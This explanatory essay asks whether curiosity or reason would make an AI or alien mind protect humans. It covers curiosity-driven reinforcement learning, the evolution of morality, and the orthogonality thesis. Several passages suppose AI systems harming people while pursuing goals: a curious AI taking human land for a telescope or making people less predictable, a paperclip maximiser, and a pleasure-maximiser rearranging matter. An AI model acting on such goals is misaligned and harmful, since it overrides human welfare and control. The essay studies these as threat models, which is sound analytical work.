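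Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new way to measure it, and says that exploring well around noisy televisions is still an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested both of Schmidhuber's early proposals in a simulated world that was partly predictable and partly random. The program that sought errors failed completely. The program that sought improvement spent only 14.6 per cent of its early training and 32.2 per cent of its late training in the predictable part. It measured improvement from one observation at a time, so a lucky match with random noise counted as progress. In such conditions it could do worse than a program that moved at random.

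Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six different curiosity drives, such as a drive for rarely visited places and a drive for observations that change the agent's beliefs. The best drive depended on the environment and the task. The drive to change one's beliefs was usually best for discovering new places and learning how they were connected, while the drive for rarely visited places was best for visiting everywhere equally often. An agent that combined the two did nearly as well as the best drive in every case. Beings on another planet might therefore have evolved curiosity but find different things interesting than we do.

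### Exploring for ordinary rewards

If curiosity is only a means to other ends, a program trained only on ordinary rewards should be able to learn to explore. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a program to choose among three slot machines whose hidden odds changed every 30 rounds on average. The program received no reward for curiosity.

The program learned to explore only when it could store and use what it found. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means knowing the odds in advance, it scored 0.70, while a standard method designed to explore scored 0.61. When the odds changed after every round, which made exploring useless, the program's score fell to 0.04. With a very short memory, it scored −0.05, no better than chance.

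This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the program investigated its options although nobody had rewarded it to. But it learned from records of actions that the researchers' software had chosen at random. Random choices soon reveal everything worth knowing in a game with three slot machines, but in Burda and colleagues' maze of nine rooms, a program with no curiosity reward never found the goal. Rentschler and Roberts also built their program from a language model that had already learned a lot from human writing.

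A learner that starts from nothing in a large world therefore seems to need some push towards the unfamiliar, or access to what others have learned. The push doesn't have to last. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a permanent curiosity reward can lead a program away from the best way of doing its task, and designers can make the reward shrink over time. Nor does the push have to be a feeling, since in these programs it was a number added to a score, and the results don't depend on whether the programs felt anything.

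### Would a curious AI protect humans?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, argued that year that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to how people treat chimpanzees, saying that we could hunt them all down but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. A curious mind has a reason not to destroy something it hasn't yet understood, especially if it is irreplaceable. Humans keep producing new languages, inventions and works of art, so a mind that studied us might never run out of things to learn.

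But Soares notes that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. A curious AI would have to weigh what it could learn from us against what it could learn by using the same land, energy and materials for something else, such as a larger telescope. It might also need very few of us. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within about one percentage point, so for many questions, studying the other eight billion would add little. It could also decide that detailed recordings were enough.

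Even if an AI kept billions of people alive, curiosity alone would give it no reason to treat them well, since wars and epidemics are at least as interesting as peace and health. An AI rewarded when its predictions fail might try to make people less predictable, and one rewarded for improving its predictions would lose interest in people once its predictions stopped improving.

Human curiosity has often led people to harm what they study. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student studying past climates, had a bristlecone pine in Nevada cut down so he could count its rings. The tree was nearly 4,900 years old, older than any other tree known at the time. American laboratories also experimented on chimpanzees for decades because they resemble us so closely. Wild chimpanzees are now endangered, and the people who protect them are usually fond of them as well as curious about them.

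Curiosity about something gives a mind a reason to keep it available for study while there is more to learn. Caring about it means wanting it to do well whether or not anyone is studying it. Someone who was only curious about a rare bird would have no reason to mind what happened to it after the last observation, but someone who cared about it would be glad to know it was thriving on an island nobody would ever visit.

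## Why do humans have a moral sense, and would other evolved species have one?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. He had little doubt that unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

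Darwin believed that these people would still have a conscience. They would feel that some acts were right and others wrong, and be unhappy after doing wrong, but they would disagree with us about which acts were which. He compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which he thought various animals had although they admired very different things. He thought any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would "inevitably" acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human.

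Darwin's explanation depends on some feelings lasting longer than others. A social animal nearly always feels attached to its companions, but hunger is strong for a while and hard to recall vividly after a meal. If a hungry animal steals food from a companion, the hunger soon disappears but the attachment remains. An animal with a good memory will keep comparing the two and wish it had acted differently. In a letter to his cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin gives the example of a pointer, a dog that should stand still when it finds game. A good pointer that gave in to temptation and rushed at a hare would regret it afterwards. Once a species has language, its members can tell one another how they ought to behave, and they listen because they want one another's approval.

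This explains regret better than it explains conscience. Someone who has hated an enemy for years and spares him in a moment of pity may regret that too, since hatred can last as long as affection, but few people would call his hatred conscience. To distinguish conscience from regret, Darwin has to appeal to sympathy and the approval of companions, so what people feel morally obliged to do will depend largely on what their group wants from them.

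Two critics objected to Darwin's example of the bees. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of his theory would end human virtue, but this is no evidence that the theory is false. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Sidgwick's objection is still better than Cobbe's, because it implies that intelligence can change what a conscience approves of.

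Darwin's claim covers only animals that already have social instincts. To judge how many intelligent species would have a conscience, we need to know why natural selection produces those instincts.

### Helping relatives

A worker bee usually dies after stinging a large animal, and she rarely has young of her own. Natural selection might seem bound to eliminate such self-sacrifice. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how it can spread. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives may also help copies of itself, because the relatives may carry the same gene. Such a gene tends to spread when

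rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. In most animals, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose an animal could use some food to raise one more offspring, but gives it to a relative, who raises three more as a result. If the relative is a full sister, rb is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours the gift. If the relative is a cousin, rb is only 0.375, so selection favours keeping the food.

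Hamilton's rule also helps explain Darwin's bees. Workers feed their brothers in summer, when the males can still mate with young queens. By autumn the males have almost no chance of mating, so b is close to zero, and the honey they eat could keep their sisters alive through the winter. The workers therefore drive them out to die.

Animals respond to signs that usually go with relatedness, rather than measuring relatedness itself. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found that people did more for a younger sibling if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. If they hadn't, how much they did depended on how many years the two had lived together as children. The same signs predicted how disgusted people were by the idea of sex with the sibling. A child adopted at birth provides the same signs, so people can love an adopted brother just as they would a genetic one.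 The affection evolved because it helped copies of a gene, but the people who feel it want their brother to be well.

### Meeting the same partner again

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why unrelated animals help each other. Biologists usually model this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

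Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that cooperation can evolve if the same individuals meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. If both keep cooperating, each can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

points. A player who defects from the start against such a partner gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which makes an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

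3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When w is 0.8, for example, a cooperator can expect 15 points and a cheat 9. When w is 0.25, a cooperator can expect 4 and a cheat about 5.3, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter cheating.

Repeated meetings make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If w is 0.8 and everybody else always defects, a single retaliator can expect only 4 points, while the defectors get 5 from one another. But two retaliators who meet get 15 each. Retaliators therefore do better than defectors if more than one in eleven of their partners is another retaliator. Relatives who live close together are likely to share habits, so cooperation might begin in families and then spread.

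Permanent retaliation works poorly for animals that make mistakes. If an accident looks like cheating once in every twenty rounds, the average partnership will last only about twenty rounds. Animals that forgive an occasional lapse can keep a useful partner much longer. A species that lived by exchange would therefore have a use for something like apology and forgiveness, as well as something like anger at cheats.

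Some animals return favours. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) reports that capuchin monkeys have consistently reciprocated food sharing in repeated experiments. To do this, a monkey must adjust its behaviour to how its partner has treated it, but it needn't think that the partner deserves anything.

### Reputation

People often help somebody they will never meet again. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 how this can benefit the helper if people prefer to help those who have helped others. In a simple version of their model, cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing another person's reputation is greater than c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 4, people need to know the reputations of more than a quarter of those they meet. Gossip makes reputations much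 easier to learn, so a species with language should be able to cooperate in larger groups.

Animals can also leave a bad partner for a better one. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish but prefers their protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter (2006) found that larger fish spent more time near cleaners they had seen cooperating, and that cleaners could learn to give up their favourite food when a bystander was watching. Reputation can improve the behaviour of an animal with a very small brain, and explaining this doesn't require assuming that the wrasse has a conscience.

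### Needing a partner

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human morality began when early humans became unusually dependent on one another, because they could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage together. People in that position have a reason to look after their partners even if the partners never return the favour.

The strength of this reason depends on how hard a partner is to replace. Suppose a hunter gets 10 units of food from each hunt with his partner and 4 from each hunt alone, and expects to hunt 20 more times. If nobody could replace his partner, the hunter would lose 120 units if his partner died, so he should be willing to give up a lot of food to nurse his partner through an illness. If he could find a new partner after two hunts, he would lose only 12 units.

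In Tomasello's account, partners also learned that each could do either part of the work, and came to see each other as equals who deserved a share of the result. Much later, as groups grew and competed, people began to apply shared standards to everyone in their group, including people they had never worked with.

Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) found some support for a link between working together and sharing. They gave pairs of three-year-olds a task that left one child with three rewards and the other with one. Children who had worked together for the rewards usually evened them up. Children shared equally much less often when each had worked alone or neither had needed to work. Chimpanzees shared no more after working together than when they had not.

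Adults may have taught these children that people who work together should share, so the experiment doesn't show that the tendency is inborn. It also can't show what happened to our ancestors hundreds of thousands of years ago. But if Tomasello is right, living in groups is not enough to produce a moral sense like ours. Chimpanzees live in groups, but they get most of their food individually. Many species that fit Darwin's description, "any animal whatever" with social instincts, would then be unlikely to develop our idea of fairness, however intelligent they became.

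### What sixty societies praise

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They listed seven kinds of behaviour that help to solve such problems, and tested the prediction that people in every culture would consider all seven good.

They used an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies from six regions of the world, such as the Maasai, the Copper Inuit and the Highland Scots. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects, and searched each for any of the seven behaviours and for signs that people thought it good or bad. This produced 962 observations, and the behaviour counted as good in 961.

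| Behaviour | Societies, out of 60, in which the researchers found that people considered it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The exception came from the Chuuk, an island people of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anybody. Seven other paragraphs said that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

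The 51 societies not counted as valuing the division of resources may still have cared about fairness. The researchers counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing. They also found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about, which suggests that many of the missing values were missing only from the records.

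The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because approval was easier to record than disapproval: the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the researchers made the first judgements. An independent coder who didn't know the hypothesis agreed with the researchers only moderately before they discussed their differences, but none of their disagreements were about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval.

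Curry and colleagues also allow that people may condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of larger or more valuable cooperation, as when thieves work together to rob a bank. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They explain the Chuuk thieves similarly, as a case where people valued a show of strength above respect for property.

In comments published with the study, other scholars objected that morality covers more than cooperation. Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sexual behaviour and the treatment of the dead. If a man has sex with a pig, for instance, people are outraged, but the reason doesn't seem to be that he is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added that moral rules can prevent cooperation. For example, many people oppose the sale of kidneys even when both buyer and seller would benefit. Curry and colleagues replied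 that rules about corpses may protect public health and that rules about sex may turn out to serve cooperation too, though they accept that they haven't yet shown this.

Bloom's other objection is more relevant to whether other species would have a moral sense. Rats and dogs also cooperate and respond to how others treat them, but they presumably have no idea of right and wrong. So the need to cooperate can't by itself explain why humans think of helping as a duty and not merely as something pleasant.

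The study is good evidence that human moral codes have a lot in common. But all 60 societies belong to one species with one evolutionary history, so they are a single case of intelligent life. The argument for expecting these values in other evolved species has to come from the games, which would have the same payoffs for any players in the same situation.

### The same values with different results

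People who share values can still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family above the group and others put the group above family, but their method couldn't measure this. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gives an example of such disagreement within Confucianism. Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should do what is right even if that means opposing his father.

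Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that societies differ widely in what they consider a fair offer. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who do little work with people outside their families, the average offer was about a quarter of the money, and the other player hardly ever refused. In Lamalera, an Indonesian village where crews hunt whales together, the average offer was more than half. These differences fit the idea that moral codes reflect the kinds of cooperation people depend on.

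Societies differ in how much they care about intentions. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies to judge acts such as taking somebody's bag on purpose or by mistake. Intention made a large difference to how badly people in Los Angeles judged the act, but very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Many philosophers would have named the distinction between deliberate and accidental harm as a likely moral universal.

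If moral judgement varies this much among people with nearly the same genes and bodies, it could vary much more among species. Darwin's bees are an extreme case, but he was probably right that another species could have a conscience and object to very different things than we do.

### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported what looked like a sense of fairness in capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys in adjacent cages each exchanged a token for food. When both got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one got a grape instead, the other often refused its cucumber, threw it at the experimenter or stopped exchanging tokens.

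The monkeys may have objected to the unequal rewards, or they may have been disappointed to get cucumber when there were grapes. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by showing a monkey a grape that no other monkey gets, for example by putting the grape in an empty cage. A monkey that objects to inequality should refuse its cucumber more often when a neighbour gets the grape than when no monkey does.

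Later studies gave conflicting results. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies, including Brosnan and de Waal's, covering more than 60,000 decisions by 302 animals of 18 species. Animals were more likely to refuse food when researchers drew their attention to something better. In the 17 studies that allowed the comparison, they were on average just as likely to refuse whether or not a partner actually got the better food.

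This is strong evidence against the claim that a wide range of animals object to unequal rewards in such experiments, but weaker evidence about capuchins. Only 30 capuchins took part in the studies that allowed the comparison, and their results are consistent with a neighbour's better food slightly reducing the odds of refusal, more than doubling them, or anything in between. Ritov and colleagues also left out studies of dogs, which measured responses differently and had often reported that dogs object to inequality.

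*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) has since reported an effect of unequal rewards in another ape. In its first experiment, the bonobos could see both foods throughout, so the sight of better food can't by itself explain a difference between their responses to equal and unequal rewards. But the experimenter handed over the better food only when the rewards were unequal, and handing it over might have made it more tempting.

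These animals are also hard to compare with humans. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, points out that a person who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game removes the inequality, because both players get nothing. A monkey that throws away its cucumber falls even further behind its neighbour. Fairness also involves more than objecting to getting less. A monkey that refused a grape because its neighbour had only cucumber would be much better evidence of a moral sense.

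### Cooperating and caring

Two shopkeepers may treat their regular customers equally well, one because she likes them and the other because he has worked out that honesty is good for business. As long as the customers keep coming back, the shopkeepers may behave identically and make the same profits. The difference appears when a confused tourist who is leaving tomorrow overpays, because the second shopkeeper has no business reason to return the extra money.

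The prisoner's dilemma doesn't distinguish between these two people, because its payoffs depend only on what the players do. Darwin discussed the difference in 1880 with an engineer, Samuel Tolver Preston, who believed that self-interest was the only rational motive. Darwin disagreed, and thought that a man who jumps into a river to save somebody without stopping to think deserves more honour than one who knows that the sacrifice will give him some satisfaction.

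Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) tested whether people ever help for another person's sake. Students watched a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were allowed to leave after watching two rounds. Among these students, 91 per cent of those who believed the woman was like them offered to help, compared with only 18 per cent of those who believed she was unlike them and so probably felt less for her. The helpers could have left if they had wanted only to relieve their own distress. Each group had only 11 students, and critics have suggested other selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt, but Batson later obtained similar results in experiments that tested several of these alternatives.

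Selection could favour caring over calculation for two reasons. The first is that an animal that loves its young protects them at once, without having to work out the effect on its descendants, which no animal could do anyway. The second is that people prefer partners who don't calculate. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) let people check what helping somebody would cost them before deciding whether to help. Those who helped without checking seemed more trustworthy to observers, and later proved more trustworthy. People also checked less often when others could see their choice. Somebody who sincerely doesn't calculate has an advantage in finding partners, provided others can recognise sincerity.

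Neither reason applies to every intelligent being. A mind that could predict the consequences of its actions before it had to cooperate might manage with calculation alone, and some minds might let others inspect their plans directly, so that others wouldn't have to judge their sincerity. Even in humans, intelligence doesn't require caring about others. Psychopaths feel little sympathy or remorse, yet psychopathy scores are almost unrelated to intelligence test scores. But most psychopaths grew up among people who did care, so they don't show that a whole species could become intelligent without sympathy.

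### Those who cannot retaliate

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us suffer for harming them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing without our permission. He observed that humans already stand in this relation to animals. Europeans in America had been tempted to imagine that the same was true of the people they found there, and had abandoned all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

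The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why reciprocity fails here. Suppose a victim's retaliation leaves a cheat with x points in each later round, instead of 1. The threat then sustains cooperation only if

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − x).

If x is 2.5, the chance of another round must be at least 0.8 for cooperation to last. If x is more than 3, even a certain next round isn't enough, because the cheat always does better than a cooperator. Repeated meetings therefore don't protect a victim who can't make cheating worse than cooperating.

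Others might still punish the cheat on the victim's behalf. Somebody who tortures a helpless animal may lose friends, because people wonder how he would treat them if he had the chance. But this protects the animal only where people see cruelty to it as a sign of how somebody treats his equals, and many societies have admired people who were kind at home and merciless to their enemies.

Sympathy can protect the helpless where reciprocity doesn't, but evolved sympathy usually has limits too. Darwin said that social animals feel it only for members of their own group, not for their whole species. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a trapped stranger if it belonged to a strain they had lived with, but usually not if the strain was unfamiliar. Rats that had grown up only with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. Some researchers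 think the rats wanted company more than they wanted to help, but either way, they usually left rats of unfamiliar strains trapped.

Human moral judgement is also partly local. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had called them acceptable. Even the list of behaviours that Curry and colleagues used describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and counts going to war for one's group as helping it.

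Solitary species have less use for a moral sense. An intelligent descendant of the common octopus might never have known its parents or needed to cooperate, so neither kin selection nor reciprocity would have given it much reason to care about others. A female orangutan, however, spends most of her time apart from other adults but looks after each of her young for years, and parental love could evolve into a wider sympathy.

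A very close-knit species could also lack much of human morality. If all the members of a colony were genetically identical, their relatedness (r) would be 1, and Hamilton's rule would favour helping whenever the benefit to another member exceeded the loss to the helper. With no conflicting genetic interests, they would have little use for promises, guilt or rules of fairness, much as the cells of a healthy body cooperate without them. They might be wholly devoted to one another and feel no obligation to outsiders.

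A species that built spacecraft would probably have had to share knowledge and work together, so it is more likely than most to have evolved some way of cooperating. Visitors from another planet would therefore be more likely to keep their promises to one another. But if they were powerful enough to ignore our retaliation, we would be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures, and our safety would depend on whether they cared about us or had some other reason for restraint.

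## Would reason alone lead any intelligent mind to morality?

Visitors from a very different planet might be able to reason their way to a morality that protected us, even if they had not evolved one. Many philosophers have thought that any being clever enough to think about how to act would discover that it ought to respect others, just as any being clever enough to do arithmetic would discover that seven is prime. If they are right, a mind could become moral without ancestors like ours, or without any ancestors.

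### Kant's law for every rational being

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In the preface, he insists that the command not to lie applies to other rational beings as well as to humans. His argument has three main steps.

1. A moral duty binds people whatever they happen to want. Somebody can escape the advice "save money if you want to retire early" by not wanting to retire early, but nobody can escape the duty not to lie by wanting to lie.
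2. Human nature could have been different, so facts about it can support only rules for beings who share that nature.
3. Moral duties must therefore come from reason, which all rational beings have in common, and must bind all of them.

Kant then argues that if such a law can't depend on anybody's desires, it can only require us to act on principles we could want everyone to follow. A man who borrows money by making a promise he doesn't intend to keep fails this test. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, and he couldn't borrow anything.

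The argument depends on its first step. Kant himself says the moral law holds for all rational creatures unless morality has no truth at all. Someone who thinks duties depend on human nature can agree that people talk as if duties were absolute, but conclude that those people are mistaken.

The test also permits too much. A mind that wanted only paperclips could, without contradiction, want everyone to make paperclips. Another of Kant's principles, that we must never treat rational beings merely as means, would forbid turning people into paperclips. But he needs a further argument to show that every rational being has to accept it.

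Even if Kant is right about what other beings ought to do, he gives us little reason to predict that they will do it. He thinks a being wholly governed by reason would always act rightly, but that other impulses also influence humans. Humans often lie, even though they are rational beings by his standards.

### Korsgaard on acting for reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value other people.

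1. A self-conscious agent can notice a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act.
2. To answer, the agent needs some idea of who it is, such as a parent, a citizen or a scientist.
3. The agent could give up any one of these identities, but without any it would have no reasons at all. It needs them because it is a being that acts for reasons, so if it values any of them, it must also value itself as such a being.
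4. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If being an agent of this kind matters in one's own case, it matters in everybody's.
5. The agent must therefore value all beings that act for reasons.

Critics have attacked the third and fourth steps. David Enoch pointed out in 2006 that a being might do everything agents do without caring whether it counted as an agent. The fourth step is even harder to accept. A chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Korsgaard replies that when somebody we are hurting protests, we can't hear the words as mere noise. That is true, but a chess player also understands what her opponent wants, and she uses this knowledge to beat him.

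### Impartial concern and mathematics

Sidgwick, who criticized Darwin's example of the bees, believed people could see by careful reflection that one individual's good matters no more than another's. But he also thought it reasonable for people to put their own good first, and he couldn't show that either principle was better. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) explains that the conflict kept him from concluding that there was only one rational answer to what we ought to do.

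*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues from evolution that the conflict should be settled in favour of impartiality.

1. The ability to reason evolved because it helped our ancestors to survive, but people can also use it to discover truths that helped nobody's ancestors, such as the theorems of higher mathematics.
2. If natural selection would have given us a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that we find it convincing is poor evidence for it.
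3. Selection would have given us the belief that we should favour ourselves and our families.
4. Selection would not have given us the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, because people who acted on it would have given away food their children needed.
5. Our conviction that we should be impartial therefore remains good evidence, while our conviction that we should favour ourselves does not.

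People have reached something like the impartial principle in very different societies. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about other families and states as they care about their own. But we can explain this without assuming that the principle is true. People feel sympathy for those close to them and like consistent rules, and together these could lead them to extend their concern to strangers. Impartial concern would then be a by-product of a human emotion, and minds without that emotion might never develop it.

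The argument may also cast doubt on more than it is meant to. An impartial person has to be impartial about something, such as suffering. But selection would have made us think our suffering was bad whether or not it was, since pain keeps animals away from injury. If the second premise casts doubt on that belief too, the impartial person has nothing left to care about. If further reflection can still justify that belief, it might also justify the belief that parents should put their children first.

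The comparison with mathematics also has limits. Mathematicians who start from the same axioms can check one another's proofs, but the principle of impartiality is more like an axiom than a theorem, and thoughtful people still disagree about it. Crisp (2025) takes such disagreement into account and argues for a more sceptical position in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article.

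### Hume on ends

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning can't give anyone ultimate goals. When people reason, they discover either facts or connections between ideas, as in mathematics. Neither kind of discovery changes what they do unless it affects something they already want. If a hungry walker and a murderer both learn that a mushroom is poisonous, the walker will throw it away and the murderer will keep it to poison someone.

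Hume accepted that, on this view, it would not be contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. We could call him unreasonable only if he had made a mistake about the facts, such as thinking that scratches were fatal.

People seem to reason themselves into new ends. Someone who has never thought about farm animals may read about how pigs are raised and stop eating pork. Hume could answer that the reader already disliked cruelty and has only learned that pigs are treated cruelly. This is plausible, but Hume could give the same answer about any change of heart, so it is hard to imagine an example that would prove him wrong.

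Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, which would mean that reason sets some limits on what people may want. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, so highly intelligent beings could have such preferences even if Parfit is right about rationality.

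### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows an agent's intelligence and the other shows its goal, an agent could exist at almost any point. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

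The thesis fits Hume's view but doesn't require it. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can move people to act without any desire, a mind might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

In its weak form, the thesis is only that such minds are possible. Software that finds the quickest way to a hospital works equally well for an ambulance driver and for somebody planning to rob its pharmacy. Similarly, a wise and kind mind could work out how to turn the world into paperclips, for example to prevent this from happening. Another mind that worked out the same plan and carried it out would seem to need the same amount of intelligence.

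The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that no goal is harder to combine with intelligence than any other. Bostrom doesn't claim this, and says in a note that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the weak form and then relying on something stronger when they estimate the danger from AI. A reader commenting on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* considers the weak form obviously true, but the strong form obviously false because some combinations of intelligence and goals would be much easier to build than others.

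The strong form also fails for minds that evolve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so its intelligence can't be wholly separate from its values. Natural selection would hardly ever produce a species that wanted only to count grains of sand. But a species can have values that keep it alive without caring about anyone else.

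The failure of the strong form doesn't always favour morality either. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi than one with human values, because the goal is much simpler. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on a more modest claim, that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal, such as human welfare or "the objective moral good". This claim is enough to justify concern about a powerful mind whose goals we don't know.

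### Three questions

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that intelligence guarantees moral behaviour only if three things are true: there are moral truths that hold whatever a particular mind wants, a clever enough mind would find them, and knowing them would move it to act. People who expect intelligence to lead to morality often treat these three claims as one.

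| Are there moral truths? | Would a clever mind find them? | Would they move it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | There is no moral truth for reason to lead to |
| Yes | Not necessarily | – | A clever mind may do wrong without knowing it |
| Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | A clever mind may know that it is doing wrong and continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every clever enough mind acts morally |

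Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, can still accept the orthogonality thesis if they answer no to the third question. Such realists think that a mind could know that killing is wrong just as it knows that granite is hard. If the mind wanted only paperclips, it would use either fact only when that helped it make more of them.

Many philosophers answer no. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports the results of a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, while 45 per cent leaned towards the opposite view. If opinions on the two subjects were unrelated, about 27 per cent of these specialists would be both realists and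 internalists (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey doesn't show how likely any of these views is to be true.

Internalism is also less reassuring than it seems. Dung explains that strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she is sincerely making moral judgements, since they think real moral judgements include some motivation. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they would say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everybody.

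*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will pursue what is objectively good, whatever its designers wanted. But if being a genuine moral agent includes being moved by moral truths, the conclusion follows from the definition. It remains unclear whether an intelligent mind must be such an agent.

Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, humans might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only pleasure is good in itself. A mind that knew this and acted on it would want to rearrange all matter into the form that produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that form. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and their descendants and giving up the other galaxies, but a mind that cared only about maximising pleasure would have no reason to agree.

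### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's argument against moral realism bears on the first two questions. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. An ancestor who thought it good to attack her children would have left few descendants. Street suggests that if we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

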